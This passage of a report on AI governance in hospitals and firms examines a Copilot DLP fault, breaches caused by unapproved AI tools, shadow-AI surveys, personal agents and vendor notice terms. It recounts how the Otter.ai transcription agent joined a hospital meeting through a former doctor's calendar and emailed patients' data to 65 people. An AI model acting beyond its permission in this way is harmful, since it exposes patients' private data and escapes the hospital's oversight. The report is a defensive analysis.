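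Breaking the hospital's own DLP rule does not automatically break the Privacy Rule. If the BAA covered Copilot Chat and only the doctor who wrote the email saw the summary, the hospital would have good grounds to decide it had nothing to report. It should still write down its reasoning. If the BAA did not cover Copilot Chat, the decision would be much harder.

A British hospital has less time. UK data protection law requires it to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Finding the relevant prompts across several thousand mailboxes could easily take longer, so the hospital might have to make a first report before it had finished searching.

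The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 483 says lawyers must tell current clients about a breach that involves material client information. A firm that had promised a client to keep AI away from its emails might owe that client an explanation even without such a breach.

### Testing a control that looks correct

The affected administrators could have checked their settings every day and found nothing wrong. Alerts would probably not have helped either, because a rule that Copilot never applies to an email triggers no alert. They could have found the fault only by asking Copilot for something it was supposed to withhold.

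Such a test is cheap. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros observed that checking the Sent Items folder looks like an easy one, and wondered how Microsoft tests its software before release. A customer can do it with invented material:

1. Write emails and files about a project that doesn't exist, label them, and put them in the places staff really use, including Sent Items and Drafts.
2. Before turning on the rule, ask Copilot about the project. Bertram calls this a baseline. Without one, an administrator can't tell whether Copilot is obeying the rule or has simply failed to find the email.
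3. Turn on the rule and ask the same question again, in Chat and in each Office program that staff use.
4. Keep the answers with their dates, and repeat the test.

DLP also has a simulation mode, which shows what a rule would catch without blocking anything. Administrators can use it to find mistakes in a rule, but not to test whether a correctly written rule will work in Copilot.

Testers have to wait after changing a rule, because Microsoft says changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. Redmond (2026) found in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* that some new policies took far longer. An administrator who tests after ten minutes may report a fault that isn't there, and one who assumes that a new rule works immediately may give staff access before it takes effect.

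Nobody can repeat the test after every Microsoft announcement, but a monthly test, plus an extra one whenever a notice mentions both Copilot and DLP, would be reasonable. In February 2026, for example, Microsoft announced that its DLP rules would soon protect labeled Office files on local drives and in other companies' cloud storage. To do this, it changed Copilot to get a file's label from the Office program that has the file open, instead of looking it up from the file's web address. Customers gained protection without changing their rules, but those rules now depended on code the customers had not tested.

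Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator who answered Banerjee's question, wrote that nothing can protect data from a supplier's code changes, deliberate or not. This is true of any control that runs on the supplier's software, and a monthly test would have shortened the problem but not prevented it. A customer can protect a few files more strongly with Double Key Encryption, in which the customer holds one of the two keys. Copilot cannot read those files even if a DLP rule fails, but this also means it cannot help with them, so few firms would want this for everyday work.

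A customer who found the fault in January could not repair it. Until Microsoft's fix arrived, it could only turn off Copilot Chat for the people with the most sensitive mail. An organization that tests its controls should therefore decide in advance who can order this, and make sure an administrator knows how to do it.

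## Hospital breaches through unapproved AI tools, and how common such use is

Customers affected by the Copilot fault had a contract with Microsoft and an audit log to search, and Microsoft was working on a repair. A hospital usually has none of this when someone puts patient data into an AI tool the hospital never approved.

### A notetaker at liver rounds

On September 23, 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met online for hepatology rounds, a discussion of patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, an AI tool that transcribes meetings, joined the call and recorded it without notice. It then emailed the people on the invitation list a summary and access to the transcript, which included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients.

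The hospital had not approved Otter.ai, and nobody who worked there had brought it to the meeting. The account belonged to a doctor who had left more than a year earlier. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the unnamed hospital dated October 27, 2025, traces the breach to two security gaps, which appear in the first two steps here:

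1. While he worked at the hospital, the doctor used his personal email address for the group's meetings, against hospital policy.
2. He left in June 2023, but the organizer did not take him off the invitation. It stayed in his personal calendar.
3. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device. The tool could read that calendar.
4. Otter.ai found the link to the September 23 meeting and joined. The doctor himself did not attend.
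5. After the meeting, it sent its email to a list of 65 people, including him.

In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, law professor Scassa describes Otter.ai as the doctor's AI agent because it read his calendar, attended and transcribed a meeting, and sent emails without his direct involvement. Scassa adds that people may not know everything such a tool does or how its default settings work. The commissioner's office called the recording inadvertent, so the doctor may have wanted help with meetings at his new job and forgotten that the old ones were still in his calendar.

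Many of the 65 people were presumably colleagues who could have attended the rounds anyway. The more serious disclosures were to people who no longer worked at the hospital and to Otter.ai, an outside company with no permission to hold the data. Scassa explains that Ontario's health privacy law bars hospitals from giving patient data to a company to train AI without the patient's express consent. The rule still applies after names are removed if someone could work out who the patients were. There is no evidence that Otter.ai trained on this recording.

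### How the hospital responded

The hospital learned of the breach only because the tool emailed everyone on the list. The hospital canceled the invitation and told the recipients to delete the message. Fifty-three of the 65 people on the list confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. Some may have left after the meeting, but the list could also have included other former staff whom nobody had removed.

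On December 17, 2024, twelve weeks after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the commissioner and wrote to five of the patients. The other two had died. The hospital sent a letter to the estate trustee of one. It knew of no trustee for the other, so it placed a copy of the letter in that patient's electronic record.

The weakest part of the hospital's response was its effort to get the recording deleted. Because the former doctor held the Otter.ai account, the hospital told him to ask the company to delete the recording, but he did not respond. More than a year after the meeting, the hospital had no confirmation that the recording had been deleted. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario recommended that the hospital ask Otter.ai directly and change its breach procedure so that the privacy office contacts such companies immediately.

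The hospital and the commissioner's office also proposed ways to prevent another breach. Some of them would not have stopped this one.

| Measure | Who proposed it | Would it have kept Otter.ai out? |
|---|---|---|
| Block AI transcription tools on the hospital's network | Hospital | Probably not, since the tool worked through the account of someone who was no longer there |
| Train staff about AI tools | Hospital | No, the doctor had already left |
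| Check the participant list before discussing patients | Hospital | Yes, if the tool was visible on the list |
| Use only hospital-approved devices for hospital work | Commissioner | No, for the same reason as training |
| Remove people from calendar invitations when they leave | Commissioner | Yes |
| Make the host admit each participant from a virtual lobby | Commissioner | Yes, if the host had noticed the tool |

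The doctor had completed privacy courses in 2021 and 2022, but neither covered AI tools. A course that explained why staff must use their work email might have prevented the problem, even without mentioning AI.

The hospital told the commissioner's office that it had an AI governance program, with a committee that included its privacy office. Such a committee can assess tools that departments ask to buy, but it had no chance to assess this one because the person who installed it had no reason to ask. The most reliable fix was to remove a former colleague from a meeting, which is an ordinary administrative task.

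Carters' *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* (2026) recommends that charities and other nonprofits take similar precautions. Law firms and brokerages could use them too, since they also hold recurring meetings about named clients and lose staff to competitors.

### A spreadsheet at Johns Hopkins

In October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore began notifying 3,182 patients that an employee had uploaded their data to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*).

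The data was in a spreadsheet about patients the hospital admitted and treated between May and September. According to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), a local news report, it may have included patients' names, dates of treatment, record and account numbers, departments, medications and the names of doctors and other staff. It did not include Social Security numbers or financial account details.

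The hospital discovered the upload during an internal review. *馬里蘭州約翰霍普金斯醫院員工誤用AI工具，導致逾3000名病人個資外洩* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, dates the discovery to September 21. Since the spreadsheet included September patients, the hospital probably found the upload within three weeks. This was a better result than in Ontario, where the hospital did not have to look for the breach because the tool itself revealed it.

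Johns Hopkins also handled deletion better. It had the employee delete the prompt, the conversation and the file from the tool's history, and asked the company that runs the tool to delete the data. Both steps were necessary because the company may still have a copy of a conversation after a user deletes it from their history. The local report does not specify how much data the company had kept or who could have seen it.

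The hospital began mailing letters on October 22, about a month after the discovery and well within HIPAA's 60-day limit. It offered patients 12 months of free credit monitoring, which is common after a breach. Credit monitoring doesn't fit this data very well, because it can reveal a loan opened in a patient's name but not whether someone has learned which drugs she takes.

*Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool* (Colon, 2026) attributes the breach to the employee, as the hospital did. Johns Hopkins had rules, and Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI Use in Patient Care* tells patients that the organization carefully reviews AI tools before using them in their care. After the breach, the hospital promised more training on its policies and approved tools. Whether that will help depends partly on why the employee used an unapproved tool. Training can tell employees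 about approved tools they didn't know existed, but it won't solve the problem for those who found the tools too limited for the job.

### Uploads in research projects

Researchers made similar mistakes at two other American institutions in 2026. Loma Linda University Health (2026), in California, announced in July that someone had accidentally uploaded a file to an outside AI platform on May 25. The file may have contained record numbers, dates of birth and limited information about orthopedic care. The upload happened during a study that an institutional review board had approved. Such boards protect the people being studied, but their approval does not mean that anyone has checked every tool the researchers later use.

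At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, people entered information from radiology exams into AI tools without patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that the information included diagnoses, treatment plans and record numbers, but not patients' names or addresses. A researcher might easily have believed that the data was anonymous, but a record number can still be traced to a patient. Weill Cornell suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted. It found out on September 6 and published its notice on November 5, 60 days later.

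None of these four breaches came from a feature that the hospital's supplier had switched on. An administrator could have read every Microsoft notice, opted out of every new default, and still had all four. The Ontario breach is the most similar to the earlier cases because software acted on a forgotten permission, but that permission was a calendar invitation, and the doctor had chosen the software himself.

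### Three surveys and what they asked

Hospitals can report only the breaches they discover, so reported breaches cannot show how common unapproved AI is. Several companies have used surveys to estimate it. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) covers a survey for Imprivata, and Pogorelec's *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (2026) covers one by Paubox. Canale and Soulis's *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarizes IBM's 2025 study of data breaches. All three sponsors sell products that the findings could help them market.

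| Sponsor and its business | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Imprivata, access management | 250 U.S. healthcare leaders who oversee identity security, AI strategy or both | 72% said that people deploy AI agents without IT approval at least occasionally |
| Paubox, secure email for healthcare | 151 healthcare leaders | 70% had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the knowledge of IT or security staff |
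| IBM, security products and services | Organizations in many industries that had suffered a data breach | One in five reported a breach involving shadow AI |

Imprivata hired the research company Vanson Bourne to conduct its survey. The 72% figure has been repeated without the word "occasionally", though it counts a hospital where this happened once the same as one where it happens every week. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the same figure for "AI tools or agents", which is a broader category than agents alone.

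Only 28% of respondents said their organization had put agents into use, and another 44% said it was testing them, which also adds up to 72%. If the question about approval covered only agents, almost every organization that had any agents would need to have unapproved deployments. That is possible, but it seems more likely that some respondents were thinking of AI tools in general.

Someone outside IT may have approved an agent that was deployed "without IT approval." In organizations with a chief AI officer, 73% of respondents said that people could deploy agents without IT approval, compared with 54% in organizations with a chief information officer. TechTarget interprets this as evidence that having a leader for AI does not ensure security. But a chief AI officer may approve agents without involving IT, and hospitals that create the post probably already had more agents.

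In the same survey, 37% of respondents described their approach to giving agents identities and permissions as ad hoc or unapproved. This less prominent result may be more useful to a hospital because it concerns how the organization itself works, which makes it harder to dismiss as one employee's mistake. Yet 86% were confident that they could see what agents were doing or soon would be able to, a figure that includes people who could not see this at the time.

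Imprivata's chief medical officer told Bettelheim that hospitals should limit an agent to one task for a set time. The advice is sound, though it is close to what Imprivata sells.

**Paubox** asked more narrowly about scripts, automations and connections between systems that staff had built with AI coding assistants. A billing clerk with no programming training can now describe a task to an assistant and get a working program that reads patient accounts. No supplier has added the program, and colleagues may not see a new icon.

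Nearly nine in ten respondents said that security or compliance staff always or usually review AI-written code before it handles patient data. Seven in ten had also found tools that IT did not know about. Both can be true, because reviewers see only the code that people submit. Pogorelec notes that Paubox did not ask whether reviewed code had caused problems, so the survey does not show that reviews fail.

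The 70% figure could overstate or understate how common unapproved AI use is. Respondents counted toward it if they had found a single unapproved tool, perhaps years ago. But a hospital that never searches would answer "no" however many such tools it had, so hospitals that search carefully may appear to have more unapproved use than those that don't.

Paubox's other findings suggest that the harm can start before anyone uses the finished program. Of the survey's respondents, 93% said that staff who use coding assistants to make or repair programs give the assistants real patients' data at least sometimes, and seven in ten said this was frequent or usual. That data then goes to the assistant's supplier. Only half had put a written policy on coding assistants into practice, although 93% had trained at least some staff. Paubox recommends testing with invented patients' data and having the tools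 enforce that rule, which would work better than another reminder.

IBM asked about actual breaches, so its study comes closest to measuring harm. Its "one in five" figure covers only organizations that had already had a breach, but is easy to misread as covering all organizations. Canale and Soulis state this limit in their introduction but omit it later in their paper.

IBM also found that breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organizations with high levels of shadow AI. The unapproved tools may have caused some of the extra cost, for example by spreading data to places that investigators then had to search. But an organization that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use probably has other weaknesses too, and the average doesn't separate their effect from that of the tools. Only 37% of the organizations had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI.

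### Asking the people who use the tools

Managers can report only the AI use they know about, but Canale and Soulis also cite larger surveys that asked workers about their own behavior. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, 58% regularly used AI tools for work. Of those users, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. In the same study, 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

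Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 2024 and reported that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft had a reason to publicize this figure, since it was selling Copilot to employers as an approved alternative. The share may have fallen by 2026, because more employers offered AI tools by then.

Neither survey was specific to hospitals, and breaking an AI policy can mean anything from uploading patient records to asking a chatbot for a birthday message. But people have little reason to falsely admit to breaking a rule, so the 44% is more likely to be too low than too high.

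The surveys also differ from the Australian interviews, in which nobody reported shadow agents. Those interviewees worked in other industries and answered open questions, while Imprivata's respondents could select "occasionally". The figures show that a large hospital should expect to have some unapproved AI, but they do not support an estimate of how many employees use it for patient data or how often that leads to a breach.

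### Dots inside ChatGPT

Until recently it was fairly clear which tools were unapproved. Otter.ai was not on the Ontario hospital's list of approved tools, nor was the Johns Hopkins employee's AI tool on that hospital's list. Personal agents, which do recurring jobs for one person and keep working when that person's computer is off, make it harder to tell what counts as unapproved. Lorica (2026), in *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work*, describes people who first used these agents for family calendars and grocery orders, then began talking about connecting them to their work accounts.

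Lorica cites figures from the security vendor Jazz Security, which are based on telemetry, data that software automatically collects about activity on a network or computer. Meta's agent, Muse, accessed corporate data at 6% of companies on the day it launched and at 39% within six weeks, despite a publicly disclosed security flaw. OpenAI's agent, Dots, reached 18% of companies in two weeks. It launched inside ChatGPT, which 85% of the companies had already approved.

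A clinic might approve ChatGPT in the spring for writing leaflets, on condition that staff keep patient data out of it. If Dots then appears in the same product in the autumn, a receptionist could ask it to watch her work inbox for cancellations and offer the free appointments to people on the waiting list. She would not have to install anything or sign up with a new company, but the agent would be reading patients' names and the reasons for their visits, which the clinic never allowed.

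Her manager could reasonably say that ChatGPT is approved, and the clinic's privacy officer could reasonably reply that this use of it is not. To settle the matter, an approval would have to specify what the product may do and which data it may read, as well as naming it. The receptionist would have had no warning from a rule against unapproved tools, and blocking ChatGPT on the clinic's network would also have stopped the work on the leaflets.

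Whether an agent is an outside tool also depends on the type of account. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI turned Dots on by default for customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organizations, and let administrators opt out. At a hospital with that product, Dots arrived the same way as Claude in Copilot, through a default under an existing contract. A nurse who uses Dots through her own ChatGPT account has brought in an outside tool, as the Ontario doctor did, even though the agent has the same name and maker. The 85% figure does not show which type of account the companies had approved or which type their employees used.

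There is a good argument for offering such agents at work. Lorica points out that companies can discourage employees from bringing their own agents by giving them a good one. An administrator can also switch off an agent in the company's account, but not one in a nurse's private account. These are reasons for a hospital to review Dots soon and decide whether to allow it. But having Dots on by default lets staff start using it before the hospital has decided.

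Jazz Security's numbers need some caution:

- The vendor could measure only companies that it had access to, and these may differ from companies in general. They are not specifically hospitals, law firms or brokerages.
- A company counts once a personal agent has touched its data. At a company with 10,000 employees, one curious person may be enough.
- A security vendor benefits if customers worry about unapproved agents.
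- The numbers do not prove that Dots spread because companies had approved ChatGPT. Muse reached 39% without that advantage, though over a longer period.

Even so, telemetry has one advantage over the surveys because it records what software did, regardless of what managers know or employees admit.

Personal agents are also hard to detect afterward. They run on the supplier's computers, where the employer's security software cannot monitor them, and the employer's audit logs record their actions as the employee's. The Ontario hospital found out about Otter.ai when the tool emailed its summary to 65 people. If it had emailed only the former doctor, the hospital might never have known.

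The agents may also do the work badly. In a nine-day experiment that Lorica cites, four always-on agents monitored six websites, and none caught much more than half of the new items. A receptionist who relied on such an agent to spot cancellations could leave appointment slots empty, with no obvious sign that it had missed anything.

### Finding agents that nobody listed

An organization can also search its own computers for AI agents. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free Windows program that does this, and tested it on one workstation.

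AI agents are hard to detect by behavior alone because ordinary software can act the same way. An administrator's script that installs updates, for example, may also keep a connection to an outside service open and run commands on the computer. The researchers wrote 12 simple agents and compared them with harmless programs, including "behavioral twins" that acted the same way but communicated with a service unrelated to AI. Two detection rules based only on behavior flagged every twin. Such rules would overwhelm a hospital's security team with false alarms.

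Agent Detector also checks which service a program is contacting, which AI tools are installed on the computer and how they are configured. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of five repeated runs. It does not read the content of files or messages. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but does not block the program. This suits a hospital where a doctor may need the flagged program that afternoon, but data can still leave in the meantime.

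The program was much weaker at detecting agents that run only occasionally, catching them in about one scan out of three. It is designed to scan every hour. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance of catching such an agent, the program would find it within three hours about 70% of the time and within a working day about 96% of the time. Real agents may follow a schedule, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The program can also miss agents that finish quickly.

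The researchers say their test was too small to rank detection programs, and twelve agents they wrote themselves are a poor substitute for a hospital's computers. Their more general finding, that behavior alone cannot distinguish an agent from other software, is convincing because the twins were built to behave identically. They also argue that unapproved software could grow exponentially if agents create new tools faster than organizations find and remove them, but this follows from their model's assumptions and they have not measured it.

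Agent Detector is not designed to find agents that run in the cloud, such as Dots, which works on OpenAI's computers. It also would not have found Otter.ai on a former doctor's own device, or a spreadsheet uploaded to a chatbot, which involves no agent. To find cloud agents, a hospital has to check its accounts as well as its computers. Administrators of Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace can see which outside apps staff have connected to their work accounts, and can require approval for new connections. Checking these connections could reveal an agent reading a nurse's work email, but not one reading a hospital invitation in somebody's personal calendar.

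## Buying and reviewing software that changes after purchase

Searching computers and accounts finds AI tools only after staff have started using them. An organization can catch a new agent earlier, when it buys software, renews a subscription or receives a supplier's notice.

### What the buyer agrees to

A large hospital that buys a patient record system usually publishes its requirements, compares bids and negotiates its own contract. Most Microsoft 365 customers, by contrast, get the software through a reseller or a volume agreement, on terms that Microsoft publishes online. The main documents are the Product Terms and the Data Protection Addendum, and the addendum prevails if the two conflict.

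Suppose a law firm signed a three-year Microsoft subscription in February 2025. The terms in force that month apply to the features it bought until it renews. But in the Product Terms, Microsoft reserves the right to make "commercially reasonable changes" to each service during that time and to attach new terms to any features it adds.

When the firm renews in 2028, its finance office will look at the price and the number of licenses. Nobody has to repeat the security review, because the product has the same name. But the old terms lapse at renewal, so this is a bad time to skip the review. By contrast, the U.S. Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) applies its rules for buying AI to contract extensions as well as new contracts.

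Between renewals, the firm would have to follow changes to the terms online. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists 23 dated updates between November 18, 2025 and November 15, 2026, and customers have to subscribe to an RSS feed to be notified of them. Most concern licensing details, but in August Microsoft added a service called Web IQ to the exceptions to its data protection addendum. The summary may also be incomplete. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, reported that the June terms removed Copilot Studio from the products covered by Microsoft's copyright promise, a change the summary does not mention.

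Under both documents, notice counts as given once Microsoft makes it available, even if nobody at the firm has opened it. The lawyers who approved the contract rarely read the Message center, and the IT staff who do read it have often never seen the contract.

Contracts also tend to name products rather than their capabilities. In the April 2025 addendum, Microsoft (2025) wrote that its business associate agreement (BAA) identifies the services it covers, and a service can gain an agent without changing its name. Microsoft also excluded most previews from the BAA and told customers not to use previews for regulated data unless it said otherwise. A hospital could therefore have an uncovered preview inside a covered service. Microsoft left customers to decide whether a product was suitable for data that a specific law protects.

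### How much notice customers got

The dates below come from Microsoft's notices and GitHub's announcements. Where a supplier gave only part of a month, the number of days is approximate.

| Change | Announced | In force | Days between | If nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot app, original date | September 12, 2025 | Early October 2025 | 19 to 28 | On |
| Copilot app, revised date | November 19, 2025 | Early December 2025 | 12 to 21 | On |
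| Anthropic as subprocessor | December 8, 2025 | January 7, 2026 | 30 | On for most tenants outside Europe |
| Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, some European tenants | By April 3, 2026 | May 4, 2026 | At least 31 | On |
| Claude in Word | April 30, 2026 | Mid-May 2026 | About 15 | On outside Europe |
| Copilot app, restart | June 2, 2026 | June 4, 2026 | 2 | On |
| Copilot Cowork | June 16, 2026 | June 16, 2026 | 0 | Off |
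| OpenAI as subprocessor | July 9, 2026 | July 24, 2026 | 15 | On for eligible customers |
| New GitHub Copilot models | July 30, 2026 | August 27, 2026 | 28 | On |
| GitHub Copilot features | September 24, 2026 | October 22, 2026 | 28 | On |

Customers had at most about a month before a change took effect without their involvement. The two days for the app's restart are counted to the first technical stage. If the app reached computers only in mid-June, administrators had closer to two weeks.

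The 30-day notice period for Anthropic included Christmas and New Year, which left an American hospital about 20 working days. The period for OpenAI left it ten. The start of notice for Europe's December 2026 change of default is harder to date, because Microsoft's November 5 announcement, made 34 days before the change, still described Claude as off by default there.

Microsoft's 30 days' notice for Anthropic was much shorter than a customer who had read the contract would have expected. In the April 2025 addendum, Microsoft promised at least six months' notice before a new subprocessor received customer data. If the subprocessor was engaged for a new product, Microsoft only had to give notice before the product became available. Microsoft may have relied on that exception, although Copilot was not new.

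Microsoft changed its promise to customers about subprocessors that support AI on May 22, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). It now promises 30 days' notice and the ability to turn the subprocessor off "until at least 6 months after notice". Microsoft called the change a clarification. Six months is a minimum, so Microsoft can keep the option available for longer, although PPC Land interprets the wording to mean that the right to block a subprocessor expires after six months.

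Whether Microsoft gave enough notice of OpenAI's arrival depends on what counts as notice. Jain dates OpenAI's addition to the public list of subprocessors to June 23, 31 days before Microsoft turned it on. Microsoft (2026) told administrators in the Message center only 15 days before. If the list counts as notice, Microsoft kept to its new rule and could remove the off switch as early as December 23, 2026. Customers whose subscriptions began before May might argue that they were still entitled to six months' notice. Microsoft (2026) published another version of the addendum in November, so customers should check the current wording before relying on either notice period.

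### How long a review takes

Published figures on the length of AI reviews are thin, particularly for law firms and brokerages, and the few available ones measure different things.

*A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* describes a long approval process, which took five years from the first security review to final technical approval in May 2026. This was a new system connected to patient records, so it is a poor guide to how long a hospital needs to review a new feature in Word. The hospital network connected the system in May 2022, four years before the final approval.

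Some reviews are short. Jose Lugo's *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor* (2026) estimates that updating an existing privacy assessment to include Anthropic takes half a day to a day. This is one consultant's estimate, and it doesn't include time spent waiting.

*The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper about building health software with AI, cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident that they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days. Reviewing an update is a different task, but a hospital that can't say what its AI has done will struggle to assess a change to it quickly.

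Waiting for a committee meeting is probably the bigger problem. Suppose a hospital's AI committee meets every 30 days. If a vendor gives 15 days' notice of a change at a random point in that cycle, the committee has only a 50% chance of meeting before the change takes effect. With 30 days' notice, the committee will meet before the change, but the notice may arrive too late for the agenda.

### Remedies that need the supplier's agreement

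The U.S. government once required two of the most useful protections together, notice and acceptance. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* describes a 2024 memo, M-24-18, that told agencies to require contractors to notify them and get their acceptance before adding AI features to a system under contract.

Memo 25-22 replaced it in April 2025. The newer memo exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, "such as a word processor". It explains that software which suggests text or corrects spelling would likely be exempt, while word processing software used mainly for its AI would likely be covered. Copilot editing a whole contract in Word falls between the two. A private hospital or law firm therefore can't assume that the government's buying rules will push suppliers to give notice of changes like those in the table.

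| Remedy | Who recommends or requires it | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of new AI functions | The 2024 federal memo, for agencies | Buyers who negotiate their own contracts |
| New functions off until accepted | The same memo | The same buyers, and anyone whose supplier offers a switch |
| Right to object to a subprocessor | EU data protection law, and DORA for critical functions | Every Microsoft customer on paper, though few could use it |
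| Access to logs | HIPAA and FINRA | Most business customers, as far as the product keeps logs |
| Slower update channel | Mainly IT advisers | Customers with Office programs on their computers |
| Named reader of notices | Lawyers and consultants | Anyone |
| Reassessment when a function changes | HIPAA, the State Bar of California and FINRA | Anyone |
| Inventory by feature | DORA and the proposed HIPAA Security Rule require less detailed lists | Anyone |

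A hospital that can negotiate might ask for **notice and acceptance** in a clause like this:

> The supplier will write to the customer's privacy office at least 60 days before it adds a function that sends customer data to a company not listed in Schedule 2, or that can send, change or delete anything for a user. The function will stay off until the customer accepts it in writing.

Sixty days allows for two monthly committee meetings, and the clause doesn't cover changes that only move a button. A small company that sells meeting notes software might well accept the clause to win a hospital's business. Microsoft almost certainly wouldn't accept it for a single clinic, because it runs one service for all its customers.

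Customers have other ways to get better terms from a large supplier. Bechtle's *Standard amendmends to the Microsoft Customer Agreement*, a reseller's list, includes a ready-made amendment for customers bound by professional secrecy. A law firm could ask its reseller about it without negotiating, though it should check whether the amendment covers new features. Some types of customer may also get safer defaults. Jain's two notices about OpenAI, one opt-in and one automatic, suggest that Microsoft already treats customers with stricter needs differently.

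A regulator can negotiate for thousands of customers at once, including those with no bargaining power. PPC Land reports that the data protection commissioner in the German state of Hesse spent three years in talks with Microsoft over seven deficiencies in its contract, including too little notice of new subprocessors. In November 2025 the commissioner accepted that organizations could use Microsoft 365 lawfully, after Microsoft committed to six months' notice for most suppliers. Microsoft introduced the 30-day rule for AI suppliers about six months later, so the longer notice didn't last for those suppliers.

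The **right to object** is limited. Under the addendum, a customer who objects to a new subprocessor can end its subscription without penalty. If the product is part of a suite, the customer has to cancel the whole suite, so a hospital that objected to one AI company would also lose its email. The off switch is much more useful, so the six-month minimum matters. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* lets its direct customers object to a new subprocessor within 30 days of notice, but OpenAI may give that notice in a blog post.

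**Log access** is easier to get, but the logs may leave out what a reviewer needs. Office 365 for IT Pros complained about the lack of audit detail when the Researcher agent first used Claude in 2025. A buyer should ask whether the logs record which model produced an answer and which company ran it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of medical and legal problems with AI, recommends recording enough to reconstruct what happened, including the system's version, instead of keeping everything as a defense. That is a sensible standard for office agents too, since a complete log would be full of patient data.

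Memo 25-22 goes further and requires contract terms that let agencies monitor and evaluate an AI system regularly, for example every quarter. When agencies run their own tests, they should use data that the supplier can't access. A hospital could ask suppliers of clinical software for the same terms. In December 2025, U.S. health officials proposed to stop requiring model cards, which describe an AI model, in the certification of some health software. If they go ahead, hospitals will need such terms more, because they will have to ask suppliers for this information themselves.

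### Remedies an organization can adopt alone

An organization can choose a slower update channel without anyone's permission, and doing so kept the Copilot app off some computers. But the channel affects only installed programs, so it did not delay Anthropic or OpenAI, which Microsoft switched on in its own service.

Naming one person to read the notices costs little and would have helped with nearly every change in the table. PPC Land quotes the lawyer Oliver Schmidt-Prietz, who argues that with AI suppliers arriving on a 30-day cycle, a review process can't "operate like an annual vendor refresh". He recommends that each organization decide who monitors the notices, who accepts or refuses a new supplier, and whether the business could manage with the feature turned off. The person who reads the notices also needs a deputy to cover vacations.

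The reader's most useful power would be to have a new function turned off before anyone reviews it. Suppose a clinic's reader sees the OpenAI notice on July 13 and asks the administrator to select "No users" that afternoon. The committee can then wait until September to discuss OpenAI, because the 15 days only have to be long enough for her to notice and act. The clinic may go without some features over the summer, but it can turn them on later. This works only when the supplier offers a switch and respects an explicit refusal, as Microsoft and GitHub did in these cases.

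The gynecology review recommends that hospitals validate clinical AI again after any material update to the model, which is stricter than office software needs. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a paper on AI that helps assess heart disease, calls for "proportionate reassessment" when a version changes and recommends that the hospital keep its own record of the version in use. Proportionate reassessment suits office software better. A new model that drafts letters might need an hour's testing, while an agent that can send those letters needs a new risk analysis.

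An **inventory by feature** makes such changes visible. An entry that reads "Microsoft 365 Copilot, approved March 2025" would have stayed the same when Microsoft added Anthropic and OpenAI. A more useful entry would read: "Copilot editing in Word. Reads and changes the open document. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models. Anthropic turned off December 12, 2025. Checked monthly by the privacy office." When a notice arrives, the reader can find the entry and see which part is out of date.

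Few organizations seem to have anything like this. In the survey of hospital leaders, only 29% had an enforced policy for listing their AI and tracing where it came from. In March 2026, Epic announced Agent Factory, which lets hospital staff build AI agents without writing code. A hospital's list would therefore also have to include agents that its own employees make inside an approved product.

A small practice can't maintain a long inventory. It could list only the features that handle client or patient data, which might fit on one page, and check their settings on the first Monday of each month. Microsoft tells customers that some AI subprocessors are on by default and that they should check their status.

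### The argument over defaults

Suppliers have a reasonable case for turning features on. Employees already use AI, and a tool under their employer's contract is safer than a free chatbot. If the approved tool is in Word, fewer people will look elsewhere. An administrator who disagrees can opt out. Topedia's *Reminder* (2026) notes that turning Anthropic off took one click.

The evidence that approved tools draw people away from unapproved ones is mixed. In the global survey of workers, 70% of AI users used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. Some of them may have used public tools less than before, but the survey can't show that. At Johns Hopkins, an employee uploaded patient data to an unapproved tool even though approved ones were available.

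The argument is fairly strong for the Copilot app, which gave staff without paid licenses easy access to a tool their employer had under contract. It is weak for new subprocessors, because Copilot already worked with OpenAI's models on Microsoft's own systems, and adding Anthropic could draw away only employees who specifically wanted Claude.

If an approved tool helps, an employer can get the benefit by choosing to turn it on. Microsoft left Copilot Cowork off by default and says that nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 use it. Those are very large companies with IT departments, but the figure suggests that a useful agent can attract customers without being on by default.

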